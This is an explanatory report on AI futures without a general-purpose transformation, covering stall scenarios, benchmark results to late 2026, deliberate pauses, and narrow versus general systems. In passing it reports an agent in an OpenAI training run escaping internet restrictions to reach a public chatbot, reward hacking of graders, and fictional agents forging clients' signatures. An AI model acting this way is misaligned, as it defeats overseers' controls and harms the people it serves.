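# Scenarios of AI Progress Without a General-Purpose Transformation

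## What a general-purpose transformation is and how it could fail to happen

A general-purpose transformation is a change in which one broad kind of artificial intelligence (AI) system does most kinds of work and the economy departs from its historical trend. Many forecasts predict something like this, with a single kind of AI worker writing software, keeping accounts and running experiments, and growth or employment changing sharply as a result. AI could also remain important without such a transformation. Progress might stall, a general system might exist but cost too much to use, or firms might take decades to reorganise around it. Seven such scenarios have different causes and would leave different evidence, but they are easy to confuse, partly because people discuss them using the same few terms in different senses.

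### Four terms and how they come apart

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. OpenAI's founding charter uses a similar definition, and the RAND study *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) adopts nearly the same one. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) instead requires a system to match a well-educated adult across ten mental domains, including reasoning, memory and perception. By that measure, the models of 2025 were strong on knowledge but very poor at storing long-term memories. The framework behind Google DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) treats intelligence as a continuum and separates how capable a system is from how general it is.

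A narrow system, which its makers build or train for a single task or a small family of tasks, can beat every human at that work and be useless for anything else. Pocket calculators are superhuman but narrow, as Musser points out in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*. The first large language models, which learned from huge amounts of text to predict the next word, were general even though they were barely articulate.

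People outside research use the term AGI more loosely. When OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, closed the press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era." Asked whether the company was formally declaring AGI, he called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a press report quoted in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026). Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived. Neither man gave a definition or a test. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026) states that no generally accepted test exists. Even a single benchmark can give conflicting evidence. On ARC-AGI-3, where a system must work out the goals of an unfamiliar environment without instructions, Astra scored 62.7% with the organisers' standard software and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning between requests. The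 organisers warn that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI.

Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined transformative AI by its consequences, as AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or Industrial Revolution. In one of his more detailed definitions, AI systems can do the tasks behind most full-time jobs, or behind more than half of the world's wages, unaided and at roughly the cost of employing people. Readers tend to underestimate how large a change he meant. His colleague Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, charted six measures of human power and well-being across recorded history. They changed much more after the Industrial Revolution than they did from the Black Death, the world wars or the "second and third industrial revolutions".

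Transformative AI need not be AGI. Karnofsky's example is a system that lacks many human abilities but can read the scientific literature, propose hypotheses and design experiments well enough to speed up technological progress as much as the Industrial Revolution did. AGI could also be too expensive to be transformative. A system that could do any job at a thousand times a human worker's wage would meet the definition of AGI, but few employers would want it.

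A general-purpose technology is one that most of the economy uses, that keeps improving and that prompts further inventions. Electricity is the standard example. It reached almost every part of life, but *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019) argues that it did not by itself change civilisation as fundamentally as the agricultural revolution did, or shift measures of human well-being as far as the Industrial Revolution did. AI may already be a general-purpose technology. *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2026) finds "suggestive evidence" that generative AI, which produces text, images and code, qualifies, and an OECD study, *Is generative AI a general purpose technology*, reaches a similar conclusion. The evidence on use is patchy. About 17% of US firms used AI in a representative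 Census Bureau survey in March 2026, compared with 88% in a survey by the consultancy McKinsey that leaned heavily towards large corporations.

### Breadth and size

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone separate two properties of a technological change: breadth, or how many parts of life it reaches, and extremity, or how large the change is. Nuclear weapons altered war and diplomacy profoundly and left most of the economy alone. Electricity altered nearly everything, though less radically than the Industrial Revolution. (They call electricity's level "transformative" and keep "radically transformative" for the Industrial Revolution's, so their "transformative AI" is a smaller thing than Karnofsky's.)

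The test for a general-purpose transformation adapts these two properties and requires both. Breadth means that one broad kind of system does most kinds of work. Size means that growth or employment departs from its historical trend. Breadth describes the machine as well as its effects because many separate AI services, none of them general, might together perform most economically relevant tasks, a possibility that Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone raise themselves. Such an economy could grow at an unprecedented rate and still contain no general worker, so each new kind of task would require a new system.

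A general-purpose transformation must be large enough to cause a clear and lasting break from trend. That is a lower bar than the one for transformative AI, which forecasters often take to mean a tenfold acceleration in economic growth.

As of December 2026, AI is excellent at some work and unreliable at other work. In results collected by the AGI Society, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of advanced mathematics, but 41.4% on AutomationBench. Half of American workers had used AI at work by the end of 2025, but only 13% used it daily. US unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026.

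Neither half of the test holds yet, but the employment figures need careful reading. Employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, when economists had expected a gain of 90,000 (PBS News, *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November*, 2026). Unemployment still fell because people left the labour force, which shrank by a million over the year (Rainey, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, 2026). The figures would look much the same if AI displaced workers who then gave up looking for jobs, so a low unemployment rate alone cannot rule out displacement. However, Rainey does not link the shrinkage to AI, and credits investment in AI with helping manufacturers add 13,000 jobs that month.

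### Capability, deployment and transformation

A technology can exist for a long time before its effects show up in the economy. Sarma and colleagues distinguish three stages. Capability exists once some AI system can do the work at all, probably inside the company that built it. Deployment comes when widely used products and workflows include that capability. Societal transformation begins when AI measurably affects productivity, labour markets, national security or geopolitics at a significant scale. Language models drafted most of their text, which the researchers then checked and revised.

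The first stage can advance well beyond the second. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and said that an internal model more capable than Astra had generated it. The model available to customers was Astra, which OpenAI used to formalise and verify the proof.

Researchers disagree about how long the gaps last. When American factories switched to electricity, productivity gains across the sector came two to four decades after the first adoption. Sarma and colleagues doubt that AI must repeat this, since software spreads through the internet almost at once (ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months) and a sufficiently capable AI might help with its own deployment. But signing up for a chatbot is much easier than redesigning a factory, so the ChatGPT figure is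 better evidence of access than of productivity. The stages also explain some apparent disagreements. For example, a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 can both be right.

Cost strongly affects how a capability spreads beyond the laboratory. Training cost is what a developer pays once to create a model, and running cost, or inference cost, is what the model costs each time it does a task. The two can change independently. Baily and colleagues report that the cost of training a model of a given size halved about every eight months through 2024, yet they regard running cost as the binding constraint on the adoption of AI agents, which pursue a goal over many steps and must process a lot of text along the way.

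Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error, with developers rewarding successful attempts. The reward can come from people who rate the answers or from an automatic check, such as whether a program runs. The method works best where success is easy to recognise.

The seven scenarios break the chain from capability to transformation at different points:

- A stall or slowdown in AI progress breaks it at the start, because no system becomes able to do most work, or none does for decades.
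- Where narrow systems do most of the economy's AI work, capability and deployment both arrive, but in pieces, and breadth fails.
- Robots that change work before general software does also break breadth, since they take over physical tasks while people keep most desk work.
- General learners that start with little knowledge and learn slowly break the link between capability and deployment: the system could learn any job, but somebody has to teach it each one first.
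- General AI that costs too much to use outside the laboratories breaks the same link through its price.
- With slow adoption the systems are good and affordable, and deployment drags because organisations, rules and habits change slowly.
- Bottleneck tasks, which output depends on and which AI cannot yet do or speed up, break the last link, so that even wide deployment moves the economy only a little.

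Some of these ideas appeared in Kokotajlo's *Relevant pre-AGI possibilities* (2020), which listed a general AI that is vastly more expensive than people and another that takes far longer to train and learn than the AI systems of the day. He called the list a brainstorm of things that might happen before advanced AGI arrives. A scenario in this report could likewise last only ten or twenty years, until prices fall or AI gains the missing ability.

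### Why most of these futures are not fizzles

*Five Worlds of AI* (2023), by the computer scientists Scott Aaronson and Boaz Barak, gives the name AI-Fizzle to a future in which AI "runs out of steam" fairly soon. AI still has a significant effect in this world, but people compare it to nuclear power, whose early promise remained mostly unrealised, rather than to the industrial or computer revolutions. *Five Worlds of AI* describes two routes to this outcome besides a technical halt. Politics could hold AI back, as many people believe it did nuclear power. Or the data and computation required could grow so steeply with performance and reliability that humans remain the better choice for most jobs.

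AI has a larger effect in each of their other four worlds. In Futurama, its impact matches that of the scientific, industrial or information revolution, and it does many expert tasks at a small fraction of the cost but remains a tool. AI-Dystopia has similar technology but far worse results, including mass job losses and surveillance. In Singularia and Paperclipalypse, AI improves itself without needing people, with benevolent results in Singularia and fatal ones in Paperclipalypse.

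A fizzle is an outcome in which AI has a small total effect, and most of the seven scenarios do not imply one. Thousands of narrow systems could cut the cost of expert work across medicine, law and engineering, which would put the world closer to Futurama. Slow adoption delays an effect without necessarily shrinking it. Factories, for example, took decades to benefit from electricity, but the eventual effect was large. Kokotajlo suggested that even a general AI too expensive for ordinary jobs might be worth using in science, and so change society a good deal. The clearest candidates for a fizzle are an early, lasting stall in progress and a running cost that never falls.

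The label "AI-Fizzle" is also a poor fit for a large middle ground. The online forum LessWrong defines AI-Fizzle as futures in which transformative AI is never created, and adds that AI's overall effect stays smaller than that of the industrial or computer revolution. If AI turns out to matter more than computers did but less than the Industrial Revolution, transformative AI will never have arrived. That outcome would be a fizzle under the first part of the definition, but it would hardly count as a disappointment on Aaronson and Barak's description. Several of the seven scenarios could easily lead to it.

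### Scenarios and forecasts

A scenario describes a future that could happen, whereas a forecast gives the probability of that future. Aaronson and Barak set out only the assumptions and consequences of their worlds, without assigning probabilities. *60+ Possible Futures*, a list that includes a world with many narrow AIs and no AGI, asks readers to supply their own probabilities.

Scenarios can be useful before anyone agrees on how likely they are. Sarma and colleagues compare them to military contingencies such as a conflict over Taiwan, which defence planners prepare for because it is plausible and consequential, without waiting for a consensus on its likelihood. This reasoning seems right for deciding which scenarios to prepare for, but it helps less with dividing a limited budget among seven of them, which is hard to do without some view of how likely each one is.

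It is hard to assign probabilities to the scenarios because they overlap. High running costs would slow adoption, and a stall in general AI would leave more room for narrow systems, so adding up seven separate probabilities would not give the chance that a general-purpose transformation fails to happen. Kokotajlo's list came with a button that generated random futures from probabilities the user chose, and he said a major limitation was that it did not account for such correlations.

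Sarma and colleagues largely assume that investment and improvement in AI will continue, whether quickly or slowly. They accept that a technical plateau, a shortage of computing power, tighter credit, a public backlash or regulation could instead cause a long stagnation, but they don't develop that scenario.

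## AI progress that stalls or slows

Several groups have worked out the stagnation scenario that Sarma and colleagues left undeveloped. They disagree about when progress slows, what slows it and how capable AI is by then. All wrote between June 2025 and June 2026, so events have already tested some of their assumptions.

### The published scenarios

*Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), published by the OECD in February 2026, describes two such scenarios based on evidence up to October 2025. In "Progress Stalls", the best systems of mid-2030 closely resemble those of 2025. They have broad knowledge and handle short, clearly defined tasks, but they still make up facts, lose track of what they are doing on long tasks, and need people to supply context and check the results. In "Progress Slows", AI keeps improving, but at a lower rate. By 2030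 it can quickly finish well-defined tasks that take a person hours or days, though it remains poor at learning new skills after release.

Each scenario has a historical comparison. Passenger aircraft got much faster from 1930 to 1960, then levelled off at about 500 knots because drag rises steeply near the speed of sound. Antibiotic discovery slowed after the 1960s, once researchers had found the easy ones. Air travel kept growing long after aircraft stopped getting faster, so the aircraft comparison doesn't imply that a stalled technology has a small effect.

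Hobbs and colleagues also gave rough estimates, for both scenarios, of the length of task that AI completes more than half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. For the stall, they doubled the 2025 figures and held them constant. For the slowdown, they extended past trends, with each doubling taking 30% longer.

| Kind of task | Progress Stalls, mid-2030 | Progress Slows, mid-2030 |
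|---|---|---|
| PhD-level science questions | 1 day | more than 1 month |
| Hard mathematics problems | 3 hours | 17 days |
| Software engineering | 4 hours | 2 days |
| Driving without human help | 3 hours | 10 hours |
| Using a computer to reach a goal | 3 minutes | 3 hours |
| Navigating real websites | 4 minutes | 1 hour |
| Controlling a simulated robot arm | 3 minutes | 1 hour |

In "Slow Burn", from the UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), progress slows only after 2028. By then AI writes nearly all code and outperforms experts in cybersecurity, but it struggles with open-ended tasks and original ideas. A fall in AI share prices in 2028 slows growth but doesn't cause a British recession. Organisations give AI little autonomy, and the economy gains very little. A companion scenario, "Open Frontier", has the same capability score but quite different economic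 outcomes. Cheap models that anyone can download spread widely, bringing modest growth and considerable job losses. The score the two scenarios share is the lowest on a five-point scale, but it still describes systems substantially more capable than those of mid-2026.

AI progress levels off much earlier in "Plateau," which Özcan, Juijn and colleagues published in *Advanced AI* on July 10, 2025, for the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels. In the version on the centre's *The future of AI* page, the largest models of mid-2026 have used more than 100 times the training computation of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, and progress has flattened further by the end of 2026. A fictional company then gambles on one last giant training run. In one ending, the run disappoints, AI shares crash, and the surviving tools become cheap and ordinary. In the other, the run succeeds,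 a rival releases a comparable model openly, and criminals use versions without safeguards. As in the second ending, a plateau might last only until the next successful experiment.

*A Medium Scenario* (Lenthall-Cleary, Gaboriault and Lopez, 2025) describes a stall in intelligence alone, meaning the ability to solve difficult and unfamiliar problems. AI agents keep getting more reliable and able to work for longer, until they can replace most office workers. Their intelligence stops improving while about 4% of people are still smarter than the best models. AI never becomes superintelligent, but it is still dangerous. Agents forge clients' signatures, a few companies gain enormous power, and addictive AI-generated media displaces friendship and family life. By the end of 2029, the economy is growing by 20% a year and a quarter of the workforce is unemployed. These changes amount to a general-purpose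 transformation, so a ceiling on intelligence is not enough to prevent one.

### What could stop progress

Models have improved largely because developers made them bigger. The computation used to train the leading models has more than quadrupled each year since 2010, and performance has risen with it so regularly that researchers speak of "scaling laws". These trends may not continue, and they imply steeply rising costs. According to Hobbs and colleagues, each generation of OpenAI's GPT models took about a hundred times as much computation as the one before. If every further step in ability needs another hundredfold increase, progress can last only as long as budgets keep multiplying. Ability might instead grow in proportion to computation, and so rise exponentially too. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) leave both possibilities open in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind study.

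Some researchers suspect a deeper limit, which is that models mostly memorise examples and fill in the gaps between them, so their vast knowledge hides weak reasoning. Hobbs and colleagues cite contrary studies in which models form abstract concepts and combine them flexibly, but add that models still reason unreliably about problems unlike their training data.

The supply of good training text is also limited. In "Plateau", the companies use up the high-quality data on the internet, and synthetic data, which models generate, turns out to be expensive and ineffective. The growing amount of AI-written text online could also degrade the models that learn from it. Hobbs and colleagues nevertheless expect datasets to keep growing until 2030, partly because models can produce and check their own training material. Genewein and colleagues think models could get round the shortage fairly smoothly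 by learning from trial and error. Records of specialised work may be harder to replace, and a lack of them contributes to the slowdown in "Slow Burn".

Reinforcement learning often depends on automatic graders, and a model may learn to satisfy the grader without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. This is one of the main obstacles in "Plateau". Every field needs its own grader, and companies get AI to write them, but these are often easier to fool. Training brings remarkable gains on tightly defined tasks, but the gains do not carry over to other tasks. Hobbs and colleagues also report that gains from training models to reason seem to generalise less well than gains from scale. They expected growth in this kind of training to slow by 2026, when the computing power it used would approach the total available for training.

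AI progress could slow for lack of funding even if researchers still have ideas to pursue. In the "Plateau" scenario, a trade war, a weak economy and disappointing products reduce funding, while in "Slow Burn" developers respond to a market correction by concentrating on selling the models they already have. Weak results and falling investment would reinforce each other, since investors who see smaller gains will pay for less computing power. There was no sign of a funding decline when the OECD scenarios came out, and analysts projected that the five biggest-spending US technology companies would invest $736 billion in 2025 and 2026.

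Chips and electricity physically limit AI progress. The power that frontier training runs use has grown 2.3-fold a year since 2011. Hobbs and colleagues cite estimates that runs 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's are feasible by 2030, but that power will begin to slow further growth around then. Chips could become scarce sooner. In "Open Frontier", a geopolitical conflict disrupts their supply, and in *A Medium Scenario*, a 32% tariff adds more than 13% to the cost of a data centre.

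Genewein and colleagues break the growth in "effective compute", which combines the amount of computation with how efficiently developers use it, into three factors. Each year, hardware gives 1.5 times as much computation per dollar, spending grows 2.5-fold, and better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given result to a third. Together, these multiply effective compute by about eleven. If spending stayed flat, the other two would still multiply it by 4.5 each year, so progress would be more likely to slow than to halt. However, the factors may not be independent. Hobbs and colleagues warn that researchers might find better algorithms only because they have ever more computing power for experiments, but they also count the long record of algorithmic improvement as a reason to doubt a complete stall.

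### The record to December 2026

Four results contradict the flattening that "Plateau" placed in late 2026.

The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real freelance projects and measures how often evaluators judge their work at least as good as a human professional's. Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* in October 2025, when the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 each scored about 21%.

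FrontierMath Tier 4, on which Astra scored 97.6%, measures whether a model can reach the correct answers to research-level mathematics problems. The best score in July 2025 was about 5%, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Epoch AI, the research group that runs the benchmark, has declared the tier saturated, so it can no longer measure improvement.

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimates the length of software task that a model can complete about half the time. The Government Office for Science reports these estimates as roughly 4 minutes in March 2024 and 12 hours in February 2026. The length therefore doubled about every three months, compared with every seven months in the trend that Hobbs and colleagues used. This is a rough trend based on only two figures, and completing tidy software tasks half the time is far from working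 dependably in other areas. Even so, 12 hours is three times the maximum for 2030 in the OECD's "Progress Stalls" scenario, and models reached it in the month the OECD published the scenario.

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with the company's AI, Claude, and said he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean community certified it the next day. A single proof doesn't establish a success rate, but it shows how far a model can get, at least with an expert's guidance, on a problem mathematicians had failed to solve for more than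 160 years.

"Plateau" allowed for large gains in mathematics and software, where graders are hardest to fool, so the freelance projects are the most informative of the four results. They cover varied work for real clients, and success depends on whether the product is good enough to accept. The top success rate rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in thirteen months, which is hard to reconcile with training that fails to carry over to other fields. The best agent still failed on nearly three projects in five.

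*A Medium Scenario* has a mixed record so far. In its story, American unemployment reaches 6% in the winter of 2026–27, but the rate in November was 4.0%. Its premise that the smartest people would keep their lead at the frontier of research looks weaker after the Riemann proof, although Lenthall-Cleary and colleagues expected superhuman performance wherever an answer can be checked. In "Slow Burn", AI progress does not slow until after 2028, so events in 2026 could not refute it.

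Whether AI can speed up its own development also affects how plausible a stall is. In the early trials that Hobbs and colleagues cite, coding assistants made programmers 26% or 30% faster in some cases and experienced developers about 20% slower in another. In its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026), Google reported no significant speed-up in Google DeepMind's progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Google credited the above-trend score of its new model, Gemini 4 Argon, to more computing power and organisational investment.

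The laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, sounded more enthusiastic in an interview on November 29. He described recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, as a major factor behind recent gains (*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, The News International, 2026). The company had released four Gemini 4 models between October 13 and November 18. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) adds that Kavukcuoglu did not claim the process runs without people.

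These accounts are compatible. AI could be doing more of the research while the research gets harder, which would leave the overall pace unchanged, and a laboratory can release models more often without improving them faster. The October report is the better evidence about pace because it draws on a measured index. The steady rise it shows counts against both a runaway acceleration and a stall.

### A stall from the level of December 2026

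AI progress could still stop, but now at a much higher level than the OECD or the Centre for Future Generations imagined. The best systems would continue to prove hard theorems, write most software and complete perhaps two in five freelance projects to a professional standard. They would not become reliable enough to take over the rest, and without new learning methods they would remain poor at learning a job through experience. The exact level is uncertain because developers keep some stronger models unreleased.

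Even if AI capabilities stopped improving, the same work could become far cheaper, which Genewein and colleagues call "Cognitive Industrialization". They estimate that better hardware and algorithms cut the computing cost of a fixed AI task at least fourfold each year. At that rate, a task that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. Almost anyone could then pay for the kind of AI run that recently found nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux operating system, or that translated a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks.

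The estimate depends on algorithms continuing to improve, which a stall might also prevent. If only hardware improved, by 1.5 times a year, the $1 billion task would still cost about $17 million after a decade. Genewein and colleagues also acknowledge that much useful work might require the largest models, and that in cyber-defence cheaper AI would lead both attackers and defenders to use more of it.

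Companies would also keep finding uses for existing AI by building it into products and adapting it into specialised models. The Centre for Future Generations' *‘Business-as-usual’ AI future is impossible, warns new scenario analysis* argues that significant change would follow even without further breakthroughs, and the think tank developed its scenarios when AI was much weaker. The Government Office for Science is less sure. In its "Slow Burn" scenario, AI's economic legacy could remain modest, much like that of information technology in the 1990s, if barriers to adoption persist. The office also warns that a quiet period might leave institutions unprepared for a sudden breakthrough.

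If AI progress stalled today, AI would probably remain unable to do most kinds of work. A break from the past trend in economic growth would be harder to rule out, because firms have barely begun to use existing capabilities.

### Slowing down on purpose

People could also choose to slow AI while further progress was still technically possible. Hobbs and colleagues include policy and public caution among the possible causes of a stall. A deliberate slowdown differs from a technical limit because people can reverse it.

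OpenAI has come closest among the leading developers. On August 18, 2026, it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning. At the time, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment", meaning behaviour their developers did not intend. OpenAI stopped a wider range of work in September, halting training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1. An agent in a training run had got around the company's internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026).

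During that pause, the Otago Daily Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that the company had shelved a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI had planned to release it in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* that its stricter requirements were slowing releases. But a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November, so the visible delay lasted only weeks.

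A longer slowdown would need rivals to join in. After the August announcement, Anthropic argued that its safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require such a pause. The leading companies signed a joint letter about "pacing" the frontier, but Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) pointed out that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping.

Voters could restrict computing power. On November 3, 2026, Americans voted against data centres in nearly every local ballot measure about them, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). CNBC counted 41 measures in ten states, and the industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents objected to utility bills, water use and air pollution, so opposition may not depend on how dangerous people think AI is. But developers turned away by one town can build in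 another, so local restrictions would have to spread much further to limit the total supply of computing power.

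## Narrow systems that do most of the economy's AI work

In this scenario, AI systems that can do nearly any job exist or are close, but firms mostly buy narrow ones. An insurer might use one small model to read claim forms, a second to match them against policies and a third to draft letters. It would use a general model only for the few claims that fit no pattern. AI could do much of the company's work this way, but no single system could take over an employee's whole job.

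Narrow systems can do most of the economy's AI work only if most work divides into tasks that recur often enough to justify a system for each. Narrow systems also have to stay cheaper or better than general ones as the general ones improve, and this second assumption is more doubtful.

### The case for specialised systems

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) sets out the most developed version of this future, called Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS). People value AI for what it does, such as driving a car or proving a theorem, and no single service needs every ability. Developers therefore build separate components and combine them. A self-driving car that talks to its passengers has components for vision, planning, speech recognition and interpreting language. To cover the whole economy, AI developers must also keep adding services, and Drexler argues that developing new services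 is itself a service that AI can increasingly provide.

The rival to his model is a single agent that improves itself and pursues its own goals. Anyone able to build such an agent could use the same technology to automate AI development and make specialised products, which are easier to test and control. He concludes that AGI agents "offer no compelling value", but expects people to build them anyway unless someone prevents it, because so many want to.

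Drexler describes the components of CAIS as differentiated but "not necessarily narrow", and he treats the "comprehensive" in CAIS as equivalent to the "general" in AGI. The complete version would include a service that coordinates all the others behind one interface. Customers might be unable to tell this system from a general worker, and the economy might grow as fast as it would with one. CAIS therefore avoids a general-purpose transformation only while each new service takes substantial time and money to develop.

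In *AGI soon, but Narrow works Better*, a LessWrong post written for a prize competition on the future of AI, the author bets that a thousand different narrow networks would beat one AGI at any real business or military objective, given equal data and computing power. In the author's view, the AGI would take longer to train, need more checking, answer more slowly and use thousands of times more computation. The author also bets that people will prove AGI possible and then not bother with it, since narrow systems will do almost everything they feel comfortable delegating.

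The first bet is weak if training on one task helps with others, because a general model then gets more out of the same data. The post's safety argument is that a network whose settings are frozen after training cannot carry out a plan, because it cannot track which steps it has finished. This argument is weaker now, because AI agents get round the problem by keeping a written record of their progress.

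Belcak and colleagues (2025), in *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI*, make a more modest claim and offer more evidence for it. They call a language model small if it runs on an ordinary consumer device fast enough to serve one user's agent. In 2025, that meant fewer than about 10 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. A small model isn't necessarily narrow, but it becomes so when a developer fine-tunes it (trains it further) for a single task.

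They argue that agents waste most of a large model's abilities. An agent breaks its goal into steps, and most are repetitive, such as working out what a user wants, extracting data from a document or calling another program. Small models could handle these by default, leaving large ones for open conversation and general reasoning. *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025), a survey, recommends a similar division, with large models as the fallback for complex reasoning, safety-critical judgement and very long documents.

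Belcak and colleagues also explain how to convert an existing agent to use small models. The developer records the agent's calls to a large model, collects 10,000 to 100,000 examples, removes private information and sorts the calls into recurring tasks. The developer then fine-tunes a small model for each task and retrains it as usage changes.

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) argue that the field should aim for specialisation, but they want an intelligence that can learn to exceed humans at anything important. Such a system would specialise in the tasks it performs while remaining able to learn a wide range of others, so their argument supports narrow products much more than narrow technology.

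### The claimed advantages

The main attraction of specialised models is that they cost less to run. Belcak and colleagues estimate that serving a model with 7 billion parameters involves 10 to 30 times less delay, energy and computation than serving one with 70 to 175 billion. But a large provider can keep its machines busy with requests from thousands of customers, while a specialised model with few users sits idle for much of the day. A firm that hosts its own models must also pay people to maintain them. Belcak and colleagues accept this objection as valid and consider the question open.

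Small models are also faster. Microsoft's Phi-2, with 2.7 billion parameters, matched 30-billion-parameter models on tests of common sense and coding while running about 15 times faster. This speed helps most when an agent makes many calls in sequence. However, *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* identifies coordination and data movement as the usual bottleneck in such systems. If so, a model 15 times faster might shorten the whole job only slightly.

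A system with one job should be easier to test than a general-purpose one because it handles a smaller range of inputs and has fewer acceptable outputs. A regulator could certify it for a stated use. Drexler adds that developers can test components separately, reuse those that have proved stable, and have independently built systems check one another. He also warns that services which work safely alone might behave unexpectedly when connected.

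Owain Evans, who runs the research non-profit Truthful AI, says his group found that fine-tuning a language model on a narrow task can make it misaligned much more broadly. A tester who checks only the intended task could miss this.

Clearer liability is a more speculative advantage of narrow systems. If a hospital buys a system that detects one kind of fracture, the contract can state its purpose and acceptable error rate, and a court can judge the system against both. When a general assistant gives bad advice, it is harder to decide whether to blame the developer, the hospital or the doctor who asked an unusual question. But the advantage may disappear once firms start combining narrow systems, because fault could be harder to trace among a dozen components from different suppliers.

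The last advantage is privacy. A firm can run a small model on its own machines, so it doesn't have to send medical or financial records elsewhere. A firm with enough hardware could get the same privacy by running a downloadable general model locally.

### When a narrow system pays for itself

Suppose a narrow system costs F to build, each call to a general model costs g, and each call to the narrow system costs n. Each call to the narrow system saves g − n, so the system pays for itself after F / (g − n) calls. The figures below are illustrative, though the starting 20-to-1 ratio of g to n is within the range Belcak and colleagues give.

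| Case | F | g | n | Calls to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting prices | $500,000 | $0.02 | $0.001 | 26 million |
| General model becomes ten times cheaper | $500,000 | $0.002 | $0.001 | 500 million |
| Both become ten times cheaper | $500,000 | $0.002 | $0.0001 | 263 million |
| General model ten times cheaper, and building costs little | $20,000 | $0.002 | $0.001 | 20 million |

At the starting prices, a firm would break even within a year if it made about 72,000 calls a day. Once the general model is ten times cheaper, the firm would need to make nearly 1.4 million calls a day, and few firms repeat a single task that often.

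Prices may also fall while the firm is still recovering its investment. A firm that makes 24 million calls a year would break even in about 13 months if prices stayed constant. But Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI task falls by a factor of four each year. If the running costs of both systems fall steadily at that rate, so does the saving per call. Total savings then never exceed about $330,000, and the firm never recovers its investment, even though the narrow system remains 20 times cheaper to run.

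The cost of mistakes can matter more than either price. If the narrow system gets one more call in a hundred wrong than the general model, and each mistake costs $2 to fix, the extra errors add $0.02 per call and cancel the entire saving. If it makes one fewer mistake per hundred calls, the saving roughly doubles.

Cheap general models weaken this scenario even if specialised ones remain cheaper. Narrow systems have the best prospects where a task recurs on a huge scale, fine-tuning costs very little, or they are more accurate than general models.

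### Arguments for general systems

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern Branwen argues that competition pushes people to replace AI tools, which give advice, with AI agents, which act. As the machine gets faster, the human who approves each step becomes the slowest part of the process. If a person accounts for half the delay in a trading system, no improvement to the software can make the system more than twice as fast. People may also stop adding anything useful. In chess played by human–computer teams, the humans at first improved on the computer's choices, but from around 2007 the humans' mistakes increasingly decided games.

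Branwen further argues that agents learn better because they can choose which data to study and how long to think about a problem. Users also want results. A driver, for example, wants directions only as a way to arrive.

Branwen's argument is a strong one against keeping a person in every loop, but it applies less directly to narrow systems. A trading program can act without approval and still be useless for anything except trading. The argument counts against this scenario mainly where people have to carry outputs from one narrow system to the next and decide what to do when the outputs conflict, because a general agent could do that work faster.

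Competition might not decide the outcome if governments or developers deliberately chose tools over agents. Keep The Future Human, an essay by Anthony Aguirre, argues that people can get almost everything they want from controllable "Tool AI" without building AGI. The Foresight Institute's similar "Tool AI Pathway" scenario describes powerful AI systems with limited agency. This path would require restraining the firms and armies that stood to gain from agents.

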